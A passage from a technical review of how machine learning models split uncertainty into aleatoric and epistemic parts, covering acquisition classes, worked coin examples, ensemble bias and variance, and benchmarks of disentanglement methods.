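The mismatch in this example is more serious than the estimation errors that Bickford Smith and colleagues measured, because it doesn't shrink as data arrive. However many times the learner tosses the left coin, mutual information stays at 1 bit and the actual reduction in uncertainty stays at zero. Their result about the best estimate doesn't apply, because these tosses never single out one model. Their definition of reducible uncertainty still gives a sensible answer, because it includes a policy for collecting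 data. The reducible part is zero if the learner can toss only the left coin, and 1 bit if it can toss the right one.

### Acquisition classes

Young similarly concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to an acquisition class, which is a set of plans for collecting further data. The irreducible epistemic uncertainty for a class is the lowest expected epistemic uncertainty that its plans can reach or approach. Adding plans to a class can lower this figure but never raise it.

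Young uses acquisition classes to divide uncertainty into three parts. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the learner knew the hidden facts. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears with unlimited data from the same source as the training data. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears only if the learner can collect data in some other way.

A forecast of three independent coin flips can contain all three parts. One coin is fair, and each of the other two has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Before the learner sees any data, the total uncertainty is 3 bits.

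| Coin in the forecast | Bits | Young's category |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | Aleatoric |
| Trick coin that the training data will include | 1 | Sample-reducible epistemic |
| Trick coin that the training data will never include | 1 | Mechanism-reducible epistemic |

The standard formulas give an aleatoric uncertainty of 1 bit and an epistemic uncertainty of 2 bits. More training data would remove only half of the epistemic uncertainty, but the formulas do not show this.

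These three parts add up to the total only if the wider acquisition class can reveal everything relevant that the learner doesn't know. If somebody has melted down the second trick coin without recording which kind it was, no further tosses are possible, and the one bit of uncertainty about its kind belongs to none of the three parts. That bit is still EU because the learner is ignorant of a definite fact, so a complete account would need a fourth part for EU that no available plan can remove.

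*Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) had already used a similar idea for systems that can sample only part of the input space, such as one that may test only settings it knows to be safe but needs to work out whether others are safe too. The paper defines irreducible uncertainty as the variance that would remain at an input if the learner knew the function perfectly throughout the region it can sample. This variance is zero inside the region and usually positive outside it.

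For example, suppose a function's values at two inputs are jointly normal, each with a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Learning one value exactly would reduce the variance of the other to 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. If the correlation were zero, as it is between Young's two regions, the variance would stay at 1. Hübotter and colleagues prove, under regularity conditions, that choosing samples for what they reveal about the target reduces its variance to what would remain if all the accessible values were known exactly. The learner may have to sample far from the target, because the most informative accessible input may not be the nearest.

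### Noisy labels and partial overlap

Young also analyses a noisy version. In terms of the coins, the right coin now lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability. Someone who knew which would still have an uncertainty of 0.325 nats about each toss. This is AU, and EU is

ln 2 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats,

or 0.53 bits. The table shows the expected EU, in nats, after further tosses of either coin, along with an upper limit that Young proves for tosses of the right coin.

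| Further tosses | Left coin only | Right coin only | Upper limit for the right coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.146 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.083 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.368 | 0.013 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 0.368 | 0.0008 | 0.006 |

The upper limit falls by a factor of 0.6 with each toss. This factor is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how hard it is to tell two distributions apart. To calculate it, we multiply the two probabilities of each result, take the square root, and add up:

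√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6.

Epistemic uncertainty can't exceed the learner's entropy about whether the right coin favours heads. If the learner gives this probability π, the entropy is at most 2√(π(1 − π)) nats. This limit starts at 1, and each toss of the right coin multiplies its expected value by 0.6. A toss of the left coin multiplies it by 1, because all the probabilities are 0.5, so the limit never falls.

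The measure contradicts the definition only if the training data contains no tosses of the right coin. If even one toss in 1,000 is of the right coin, unlimited training data will remove the EU, as the definition requires. But after 100 tosses, expected EU is still about 0.35 nats, because the learner has probably not seen the right coin yet. After 10,000 tosses, it is below 0.02 nats. The number of tosses needed is roughly inversely proportional to the right coin's share of the data, so a limited number of tosses may barely reduce EU even when unlimited data would remove it.

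### What a single observation is worth

Young derives an exact formula for how much an observation reduces EU. Let J be the hidden fact, Y the outcome to be predicted and Z the new observation. All the quantities below take the existing data as given. Z and Y together provide a certain amount of information about J, which we can add up in either order:

I(J; Y) + I(J; Z | Y) = I(J; Z) + I(J; Y | Z).

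The first term on the left is the EU before the observation, and the last term on the right is the expected EU after it. Rearranging gives

fall in EU = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y).

The first term of the result is the information Z gives about J, as in BALD. The second is the information Z would still give about J if the outcome being predicted were already known. With the noisy right coin, one toss gives 0.368 nats of information about which kind of coin it is, and would still give 0.146 nats if that outcome were known. EU therefore falls by the difference, 0.222 nats, as in the table.

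New data can also increase epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two fair coins, one red and one blue, are tossed independently and hidden under cups, and someone has to forecast how the red coin landed. Let the hidden fact J be how the blue coin landed. Knowing J would not help the forecast, so the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. A friend then looks under both cups and reports only that the coins match. The forecast for the red coin is still 50%, but knowing J would now reveal the answer, so AU has fallen from 1 bit to zero and EU has risen from zero to 1 bit.

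This is Young's exclusive-or example, named after the logical operation that checks whether two bits differ. Someone who heard only the friend's report would learn nothing about the blue coin, so the first term of the formula is zero. Someone who already knew the red coin could work out the blue one from the report, so the second term is 1 bit. The formula therefore gives a fall of −1 bit, which means that EU rises by 1 bit.

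An observation can raise EU without harming the prediction, so Young goes too far in describing such observations as harmful. The friend's report raises EU but leaves total uncertainty unchanged, and it makes looking under the blue cup worthwhile. For an exact Bayesian learner, an observation never raises the expected total uncertainty. A learner that chose data only by how much they reduce EU would avoid the report, even if it could look at the blue coin next.

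Epistemic uncertainty can't rise on average under the usual assumption that labels are independent once the model is known, which Bickford Smith and colleagues make in their 2023 paper. Under this assumption, Young's formula reduces to the mutual information between Z and Y, which is EPIG for a single target and is never negative. Tosses of the left coin are then worth zero. The friend's report breaks this assumption because the report is linked to the red coin even for someone who knows the blue one.

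Young's claim that such training data "generically increases" EU also relies on a case without this independence. There, the hidden fact determines only how strongly a smooth function varies outside the training range, so the function's values remain uncertain even when that fact is known. The formulas therefore class uncertainty about those values as aleatoric. In simulations with training inputs between −3 and 3, EU at an input of 4 rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32. If the modeller counted the function's values among the unknowns, uncertainty about them would be epistemic from the start, and more data would not increase EU on average.

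### Reducible by some data

A natural reply to Young is that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle by some data, and a toss of the right coin is such data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman support this reading when they write that EU can be reduced "in principle", as does ICLR Blogposts when it mentions training on more data "from new regions of the input manifold". But when Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain how data reduce uncertainty, they keep the data-generating distribution fixed. Young's example contradicts this narrower reading. Young argues that the reply gives up the literal definition and makes reducibility depend on an acquisition class.

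The reply also needs a limit on what counts as data. If any information is allowed, a learner could measure the launch speed of an ordinary coin, and much of what people call noise would become reducible. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), Gruber and colleagues note that reducibility depends heavily on what people define as knowledge. One reasonable limit is to allow labels for any input but keep the features describing each input fixed. The uncertainty about Young's right coin is then epistemic and the noise in the left coin is aleatoric, as in the standard formulas. This fixes the definition whenever such labels would eventually identify the right model, but a high EU would no longer be a reason to collect more of the same data.

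Young responds that researchers still rely on the narrower definition in practice, even if they would not defend it. Some active learning systems respond to high EU by collecting more data from the usual source, and the formula for one widely used estimator makes EU shrink as data accumulate. The criticism doesn't apply to every active learning system. BALD scores a toss of the left coin at zero and a toss of the noiseless right coin at 1 bit, so it would choose correctly if both were available. The problem arises when the pool contains only the left coin, or when a system uses the EU of a prediction to decide how much data to collect without checking what those data would reveal about that prediction.

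Researchers also test estimators by checking that estimated EU falls as the training set grows. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating ensembles, compares models trained on 10% and 100% of six text datasets. For ensembles of 50 models, estimated EU was lower with the larger training set on all six datasets, while estimated AU did not fall systematically. The paper concludes that this agrees well with theory. The check is useful when the test examples resemble the training data, but an estimator that behaved this way on Young's right coin would be wrong, because the coin's true EU stays the same. The paper calls for more research before people use such estimates to guide data collection.

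Young offers a statistical test for whether the training data are relevant to a prediction. If they are irrelevant, the true EU can't fall on average as more data are collected, so a significant fall shows that they are relevant. In simulations, the test detected a fall in all ten runs with relevant data and in none of the ten with irrelevant data. The absence of a fall is much weaker evidence that the data are irrelevant, because learning may just be slow, as it is when only one toss in 1,000 is of the relevant coin. The test requires an accurate value for EU, which Young could compute because the simulations used known probabilities. For a network trained on photographs, researchers would have to estimate EU, and Young proves that one estimate, disagreement within an ensemble, can fall to zero while the true EU stays high.

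## Errors that ensembles and posteriors do not register

Disagreement between candidate models reveals only the errors that they don't share. Suppose the outcome is exactly x², with no noise, for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a learner considers only straight lines. The best line is flat, at a height of 1/3. After 10,000 examples, the prediction of a standard Bayesian analysis at x = 1 has an epistemic standard deviation of about 0.006. The true value there is 1, so the error is 0.67, more than 100 times as large. The analysis also treats the misfit as noise with a variance of about 0.09, although the true noise variance is zero.

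If the true function is a curve and every candidate is a straight line, more examples would only make the posterior narrower, because Bayes' rule can't give any weight to a function that is not among the candidates. The members of an ensemble of straight lines would all give the same wrong answer for the same reason.

### Bias and two kinds of variance

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Sebastián Jiménez, Mira Jürgens and Willem Waegeman divide a model's reducible error into three parts by imagining that someone repeats the training many times. Model bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over all training sets and random seeds. Data variance is the variation that comes from using a different training set of the same size. Procedural variance is the variation that comes from a different random seed, which sets the starting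 weights and the order of the examples. For squared error, the parts add up:

expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + data variance + procedural variance.

For example, suppose the true distance to a wall is 2 metres, and four networks estimate it.

| Training set | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| B | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The overall average is 2.5, so the bias is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. The two training sets' averages each lie 0.2 from 2.5, which gives a data variance of 0.04. Each prediction lies 0.1 from the average for its own training set, which gives a procedural variance of 0.01. The sum is 0.30, which equals the average squared error of the four predictions. Somebody with only training set A would see predictions of 2.2 and 2.4 and estimate an EU of 0.01.

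The same identity holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, with a divergence in place of the squared distance and an average that depends on the rule. For the logarithmic loss, the average is the geometric mean of the models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.

Bias has two sources. Approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best model in the class, as with the straight lines. Estimation bias is the gap between that best model and the average trained one. Jiménez and colleagues think estimation bias deserves more attention, because large neural networks can approximate almost any function but have to learn from limited data. Training methods therefore favour simple functions, which makes predictions more stable but can pull them all away from the truth in the same direction. Some theoretical work assumes there is no approximation error. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*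 (2025), for instance, assumes that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true probabilities exactly.

Whether bias counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on which changes are allowed. If the learner must keep to straight lines, no amount of data will remove the error, so it looks aleatoric, but the error disappears if the learner may switch to curves. Young's acquisition classes don't settle the matter, because they contain plans for collecting data but not for changing the model. Jiménez and colleagues call bias epistemic, since they count a better model or learning algorithm among the ways to reduce epistemic uncertainty. This seems the better choice, because somebody who knew the true outcome for each input would have no uncertainty in the x² example, and calling the error noise would discourage an engineer from looking for a better model.

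### How bias becomes apparent noise

Kendall and Gal's loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error, so it can't tell noise from bias. Suppose a network's prediction is off by b and the true noise variance is σ². Each error is then b plus noise, and its square is b² + 2b × noise + noise². The middle term averages to zero, which leaves

fitted variance = b² + σ².

With a bias of 0.3 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the fitted variance is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, ten times the true noise variance of 0.01. (The formula in the main text of *Position* adds σ² to an error that already includes it, which would give 0.11. The appendix has the correct version.)

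Two ensembles of two networks each show how this affects the split. The true mean outcome is 0, and the noise variance is again 0.01.

| The two networks' predictions | AU | EU | Expected squared error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 and −0.3 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

In the first row, total uncertainty (TU) matches the expected error exactly, but the formulas class all of it as aleatoric. In the second row, the two errors cancel and the average is exactly right, yet EU is high, so an alarm based on EU would go off only for this ensemble. AU is still ten times too large, because each network has learned the size of its own error.

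### The synthetic curve and the taxi trips

Jiménez and colleagues tested these arguments on artificial data in which the hard part of the curve and the noisy part lie in different places:

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise with variance x⁴.

Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full waves with very little noise. Beyond 0.4 it is smooth but increasingly noisy. Only about 18% of the inputs fall below 0.4, so a training set of 100 examples has roughly 18 points covering all those waves. An accurate split would give high epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and high aleatoric uncertainty above it.

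One deep ensemble consisted of ten networks trained on the same data with different seeds. On the left, the networks missed much of the curve in the same way. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty was much too high there, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low.

To measure the true variance, they drew 20 training sets from the same process and trained ten networks on each, using different seeds. They call the distribution of these 200 predictions the reference distribution. Its variance splits exactly into data variance and procedural variance. The table compares the average of this variance with the EU estimates from several methods.

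| Source of the estimate | 100 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.2 | 0.49 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.1 | 0.38 |

A bootstrap ensemble trains each network on a random resample of the data to imitate drawing new training sets, but the resampling did not close the gap. The last two methods approximate the Bayesian posterior over the weights, and their estimates were far too high, which Jiménez and colleagues attribute to a failure to learn the curve. The figures in the table exclude bias. For the deep ensemble, bias averaged 0.147 with 100 examples and 0.100 with 500, while the square root of its average EU was only about 0.08 and 0.06.

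The paper concludes that deep ensembles capture only procedural variance. An ensemble can't capture data variance directly, since every network in it is trained on the same data. But the paper also reports that procedural variance was larger than data variance at almost every input, so an estimate of 0.007 out of 0.041 suggests that the ensemble missed some of the procedural variance too.

They repeated the comparison with 1.2 million records of New York taxi trips, using networks that predicted the logarithm of a trip's duration. They divided the records into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each. The variance of the predictions averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the records gave an EU of 0.0083, closer to the procedural part than to the total. The ensemble's estimate was too low for about 80% of trips according to the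 paper's text, or about 70% according to a figure caption.

Bias had little effect on average AU in the taxi data. The ensemble's estimate was 0.1222, against a reference value of 0.1218, although the difference was larger where predictions were worse. But the reference value came from networks of the same kind trained on all the records, so it includes any bias they share with the ensemble. The artificial data are stronger evidence that bias leaks into AU, because the true noise is known.

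### How training controls disagreement

Ensembles can also fail to show EU when their forecasts are the best available. In Young's noisy coin example, the training tosses give no information about whether the right coin lands heads 90% or 10% of the time, so EU stays at 0.368 nats. Suppose several networks learn from many simulated versions of this problem, with a new right coin each time. A forecast of 50% has the lowest expected loss, so every well-trained network will give that forecast and the networks will not disagree. The coin's bias is still unknown, but each network has already averaged over the two possibilities. The formulas then class all 0.693 nats of TU as aleatoric, although only 0.325 nats are noise.

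Young proves that this collapse happens for ensembles of any size under three assumptions:

- The networks can represent the best forecast given the data, and no other forecast has as low an expected loss.
- With enough training, networks with any seed approach that forecast.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded, changes continuously with the predictions, and is zero when they are identical.

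Mutual information meets the last condition when the number of possible labels is finite. In ten repeats with ensembles of eight small networks, average estimated epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training. For the estimate to be correct, half of the networks would have to predict 90% and the other half 10%, but training on the logarithmic loss pushes all of them towards 50%.

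These assumptions describe systems trained on many simulated datasets better than they describe an ordinary deep ensemble, which is trained on a single dataset. Young's other theorem is closer to the ordinary case. It concerns linear models that have more weights than training examples and are trained on noiseless outcomes, using gradient descent on squared error in infinitely small steps. Each starting weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance α².

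For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs (1, 0) and outcome 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 but never changes w₂, because w₂ has no effect on that example. At the new input (1, 2), each model in an ensemble predicts 3 plus twice its own starting value of w₂. If those starting values have standard deviation α, the variance of the predictions is 4α², which is 0.04 when α is 0.1 and 4 when α is 1, even though the data are the same.

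In general, the ensemble's variance at an input x is

α² ‖Px‖²,

where Px is the part of x that lies outside the directions covered by the training examples. If a Bayesian's prior beliefs about each weight have variance τ², the true epistemic variance is τ² ‖Px‖². The ensemble's estimate is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be arbitrarily large or small. In simulations with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 models per ensemble, the measured variance differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%. It matched the true epistemic variance only when the starting weights happened to have the same scale as the prior.

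Young's conclusion that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not EU is too strong for the linear case. The factor (α/τ)² is the same for every input, so the ensemble ranks inputs in the same order as the true EU and gives zero wherever the data determine the answer. Only the scale is arbitrary, and Young cites work by Ian Osband and colleagues showing how to correct it by drawing the starting weights from the prior and adjusting the training to match. No such correction is possible in the coin example, because every estimate approaches zero. Young expects practical ensembles, with limited training and tuned starting weights, to fall between the two cases.

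### Disagreement in larger networks

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that EU decreased with network size. They had expected it to increase, because a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks, and networks with dropout, on handwritten digits and small photographs, varying the width of the hidden layers and the amount of data. On the digits, wider networks had lower EU for any given training set. On the photographs, EU was low for wide networks trained on few examples, where the researchers had expected a peak.

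The wider networks' lower EU isn't necessarily a mistake, since they were also somewhat more accurate and their predictions may have depended less on chance. The results with little data are harder to defend, because a network that has seen few photographs still has a lot to learn. In another experiment, with ensembles of a standard image network, EU rose as the training set grew towards 1,000 photographs and fell only after that. With small training sets, EU was about the same for photographs the ensemble misclassified as for those it classified correctly.

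Kirsch (2024) offers one possible explanation in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. If the predictions of separate networks have variance v, the average predictions of separate groups of 12 have variance v/12. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on photographs into groups, and EU measured between the groups shrank as the groups got larger. The networks disagreed as much as before, but most of the disagreement was now within the groups. Kirsch suggests that a wide network works like such a group, because it averages over many internal parts that would make different predictions.

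To test this, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one trained on digits by learning which of its weights each should keep. The smaller networks disagreed almost as much as an ordinary ensemble of ten wide networks. Kirsch points out that this result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. The method searches for ten selections of weights that differ as much as possible, so the search itself may have produced some of the disagreement.

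Later studies have found similar effects in other kinds of networks, though the implications sometimes differ. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks that process graphs, which are sets of items with links between them. The members of an ensemble agreed even when the inputs had shifted away from the training data and errors had grown, and using an ensemble then improved the logarithmic loss by less than 3%.

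The results for language models are more favourable. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides EU into a visible part, the disagreement within an ensemble, and an invisible part, which that disagreement misses. Across many models, disagreement fell in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20, so making the models ten times as large reduces disagreement by 17% to 37%. The invisible part fell faster, so ensembles of larger models captured a growing share of EU even though their estimates got smaller. Falling disagreement alone therefore can't show whether the estimates are getting worse.

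### A gap that the model cannot compute

Raghad Alamri, Michele Caprio and Gavin Brown accept that EU estimates leave out bias but deny that this is a fault. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, from July 2026, they reverse the usual test of a forecast. Instead of scoring the model's probabilities on real outcomes, they score the true probabilities on outcomes drawn from the model. They call the expected loss the subjective risk. For the logarithmic loss, its average over the candidate models is

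expected subjective risk = D(p̄ ‖ p) + EU + AU,

where p̄ is the average prediction, p is the true distribution and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. EU and AU are the usual mutual information and average entropy, and both depend only on the model's predictions. The first term is the bias, and nobody can calculate it without knowing p.

Suppose the true probability that a scan shows a tumour is 0.9. If two networks both predict 0.5, their EU is zero and their AU is 1 bit. If they instead predict 0.9 and 0.1, their EU is 0.53 bits and their AU is 0.47 bits. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so the bias is 0.74 bits in both. If the true probability were 0.5, the bias would be zero for both ensembles, but EU and AU would not change.

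Alamri and colleagues regard the bias term as a check against reality and not as a kind of uncertainty. On this view, estimates of a model's uncertainty fail to detect its bias because they measure something else. The disagreement with Jiménez and colleagues is largely about what the word "epistemic" should cover. Bias doesn't belong in EU if EU describes how unsure a model is, but leaving it out is a serious omission if EU is supposed to warn that a better model or more data would improve a prediction. Either way, finding the bias requires information from outside the model. Labelled test cases show the total error, but separating bias from noise usually takes several outcomes for the same input. Researchers can also use these repeated outcomes to train a model to output its own EU.

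If EU were defined as the distance from the truth, a network that guessed correctly by luck in a region where it has no data would have an EU of zero. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by averaging over every function still plausible given the data. For squared error, EU is then the variance of the plausible values plus the squared distance between the network's prediction and the mean of those values. If the plausible values have a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 0.04, and the network predicts 2.5, EU is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. A lucky guess of exactly 2.0 would still have an EU of 0.04.

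### Lower bounds and rankings

Jiménez and colleagues advise people working on safety-critical systems to treat EU estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty, to check for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge, and to use several methods. A high estimate would then still be a reason for caution, but a low one would not show that a prediction is safe.

This is sensible advice for deep ensembles, whose estimates were too low on average in both of their experiments, but it isn't guaranteed to hold. In the synthetic task with 100 examples, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave an EU about 50 times the variance of the reference distribution, far more than the missing bias could explain. Young's linear ensembles can also overestimate EU by any factor if their starting weights are large enough. Alamri and colleagues prove that mutual information is a lower bound on what they call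 subjective estimation error. But that error compares the candidate models with the single model that best represents them collectively, so it can be zero even when all the candidates are wrong.

Many uses of EU need only a ranking. A hospital that can send 100 scans to an expert needs to know which 100 to choose, and multiplying every estimate by ten wouldn't change the choice. Wizgall and colleagues tested how well 17 methods rank real inputs from 13 datasets. They generated outcomes for these inputs from known random processes, so they could calculate the correct EU. The rank correlation between estimated and correct EU, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. For AU it ranged from 0.42 to 0.86.

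The best of these methods would help choose which cases to review, while the worst would be little better than choosing at random. The methods also ranked in a fairly stable order across datasets and types of noise, so the choice of method matters. But every method's estimates followed the variance of the plausible functions more closely than the full EU, which also includes the network's distance from the average of those functions. Ranking cases by these estimates is therefore most likely to miss inputs on which all the plausible functions make the same mistake.

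## Whether the two estimates separate in experiments

Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty (AU) and epistemic uncertainty (EU) can each rank inputs well without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Total uncertainty (TU) usually rises both when a network has seen little data and when its labels are noisy, so someone who reported TU as both AU and EU would appear to have a good estimate of each. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) call this the "Total Uncertainty Trap" in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*.

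They argue that disentanglement requires four conditions. The AU estimate has to track the true noise, the EU estimate has to track the network's lack of knowledge, and neither estimate can change with the other's source of uncertainty. To check all four, researchers must vary the noise and the lack of knowledge one at a time. They can add noise by giving some examples random labels, and increase the lack of knowledge by training on fewer examples.

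Some studies check only one of these conditions. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) reports that EU from dropout tracked how well a chest X-ray classifier generalised as its training set size changed, but TU might have tracked this too.

Separation is also hard to test on existing, unmodified data, because aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are often high for the same inputs. For example, if ambiguous photographs are rare in a training set, epistemic uncertainty will be highest for the photographs with the noisiest labels. Even perfect estimates of the two would then be correlated, so a test has to allow for the correlation already in the data.

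### Early experiments

In 2022, Valdenegro-Toro and Mori adapted Kendall and Gal's approach for classification. As de Jong and colleagues describe the method, the network predicts a mean and a variance for each class's score. To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, we draw random scores using the average predicted variance, turn each draw into probabilities, average the probabilities and take the entropy of the result. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, we do the same with the variance of the predicted means across repeated passes through the network.

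Both entropies are calculated from the same average scores, which limits how far they can separate. Suppose there are only two classes and every pass gives both the same score. The passes agree completely, so the variance used for EU is zero. But each class still gets a probability of 50%, so the EU estimate is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes.

A year later, Wimmer and colleagues tested the entropy formulas on handwritten digits, small photographs and artificial images of rectangles. They used ensembles of ten networks and the Laplace approximation, which draws sets of weights from a normal distribution centred on the weights of a single trained network.

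| Change | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Training set grows from 1% to 100% | EU falls, AU rises to its true level | EU generally fell, but AU also fell in three of four cases |
| Images lose resolution | AU rises, EU rises somewhat | AU rose, but EU mostly stayed very low |
| Rectangles become almost square | AU rises | Mainly AU rose in the ensemble, mainly EU with Laplace |
| Irregular polygons replace rectangles | EU rises | Both rose in the ensemble, almost only EU with Laplace |

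The first expectation depends on their disputed axioms, and De Jong and colleagues question the second, arguing that some of these ways of adding noise may also add ignorance. The rectangle results are more informative. The two learners used the same formulas but gave nearly opposite answers, so the way they approximate the posterior must affect the split.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), the largest of the early studies, compared 19 methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 18 of them on ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes. Twelve of the methods give a second-order distribution that the formulas can split into AU and EU. On ImageNet, the rank correlation of the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them.

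To see how much of the correlation between the two estimates was unavoidable, they compared the epistemic estimates with the disagreement among people who had labelled the same photographs, which they took to be the true noise. The rank correlation was at most 0.45, so they concluded that the much higher correlations between the two estimates came from the formulas rather than from ImageNet.

They also looked for better pairs of estimators. To test estimates of EU, they mixed ordinary photographs with corrupted ones, on which accuracy was 27% lower. They then measured each method's AUROC, the probability that a random corrupted photograph gets a higher uncertainty than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, did best. To test estimates of AU, they measured the rank correlation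 with annotators' disagreement. It was between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost all methods, but the Mahalanobis estimates were unrelated to the disagreement. When they paired the Mahalanobis method with an ordinary network's uncertainty, the two estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.15.

The pair shows that two useful scores can be almost unrelated on ImageNet. It is weaker evidence that either score measures ignorance, because the researchers had trained the Mahalanobis method to detect corruptions of the same severity as those in the test. The method's advantage disappeared at the next level of severity.

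### Changing noise and data separately

De Jong and colleagues, in a paper first titled *How disentangled are your classification uncertainties?*, ran the two experiments that their conditions require. They trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, and in a separate experiment they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. They used CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing, chemical measurements of wines, and brain recordings.

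Nobody can observe the true uncertainties, so they used lost accuracy as a substitute. If accuracy falls because there are fewer examples, ignorance has increased, and if it falls because labels are wrong, noise has increased. They combined four correlations with lost accuracy into an error score:

error = ¼ (|r₁ − 1| + |r₂ − 1| + |r₃| + |r₄|).

Here r₁ is the correlation for AU when noise changes, and r₂ is the correlation for EU when the amount of data changes. Both should be 1. The correlations r₃, for AU when the amount of data changes, and r₄, for EU when noise changes, measure leakage and should be 0. If TU followed lost accuracy perfectly, reporting it as both AU and EU would make all four correlations 1 and give an error of 0.5.

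| Approximation to the posterior | Entropy formulas | 2022 method |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| DropConnect (switches off random connections) | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Flipout (draws random weights) | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.43 | 0.59 |

These are averages over the four datasets. The entropy formulas did slightly better than reporting TU twice, and the 2022 method did worse. With the entropy formulas, each estimate mostly followed its own cause, so most of the error came from leakage. On CIFAR-10, AU rose as the training set grew, whereas Wimmer and colleagues had seen it fall. One possible reason is that de Jong and colleagues trained for more passes through the data on smaller training sets, which may have made those networks more confident.

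An ensemble trained from scratch gave a clearer result on ImageNet. EU had a correlation of 0.97 with the accuracy lost through lack of data, and an absolute correlation of only 0.015 with the accuracy lost through shuffled labels. AU followed the shuffled labels almost perfectly, but it also had an absolute correlation of 0.95 with the accuracy lost through lack of data, so EU met both of its conditions and AU met only one.

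De Jong and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained three copies of it further on CIFAR-10. The error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for a model trained from scratch, and EU was very small throughout. The copies began with the same weights, which may have kept their predictions similar.

Correlations do not show how large the leakage is. If AU rose only from 0.50 to 0.51 bits, but linearly as accuracy fell, r₃ would be −1 and would add as much to the error as a linear rise to 0.90 bits. The tests also compare averages over whole datasets, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good results at this level may not guarantee separation for individual inputs.

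### Unfamiliar inputs as a test of ignorance

Other recent studies use tasks to check the estimates. Baur, Samek and Ma (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, tested 13 methods on a transformer and a convolutional network. They corrupted X-rays with noise, blur and other changes, and expected EU to detect these images better than AU. EU did so with only three methods on the transformer and four on the convolutional network, including ensembles in both cases.

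But a corrupted X-ray may be hard to read because information is missing, and training on more images would not restore it. Baur and colleagues cite motion artefacts as a source of AU, yet their test of EU includes motion blur as a corruption. A high AU on such an image could be correct. The same doubt applies to some of the corrupted photographs that Mucsányi and colleagues used.

Even without corruption, detecting unfamiliar inputs is an imperfect test of EU. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on measurements of white wines and tested whether the models' EU could identify red wines. When the red wines were far from the training data, the methods ranked in much the same order as when the researchers compared their estimates directly with the correct EU. They then chose red and white wines equally far from the training data, and the two rankings no longer agreed. An ordinary ensemble came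 first, with an AUROC of 0.67, while the two methods that had estimated EU best in the direct comparison scored only 0.53 and 0.55.

Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, ran several tests on models that outline structures in medical images. They combined four ways of modelling AU with five ways of handling EU, which gave 19 workable combinations, and tried them on lung scans, throat cancer scans and retinal photographs. They expected EU to detect unfamiliar images better than AU in one test, and AU to better predict where annotators would disagree in another. A third test compared TU with its parts on calibration, meaning whether stated confidence matches how often the model is right.

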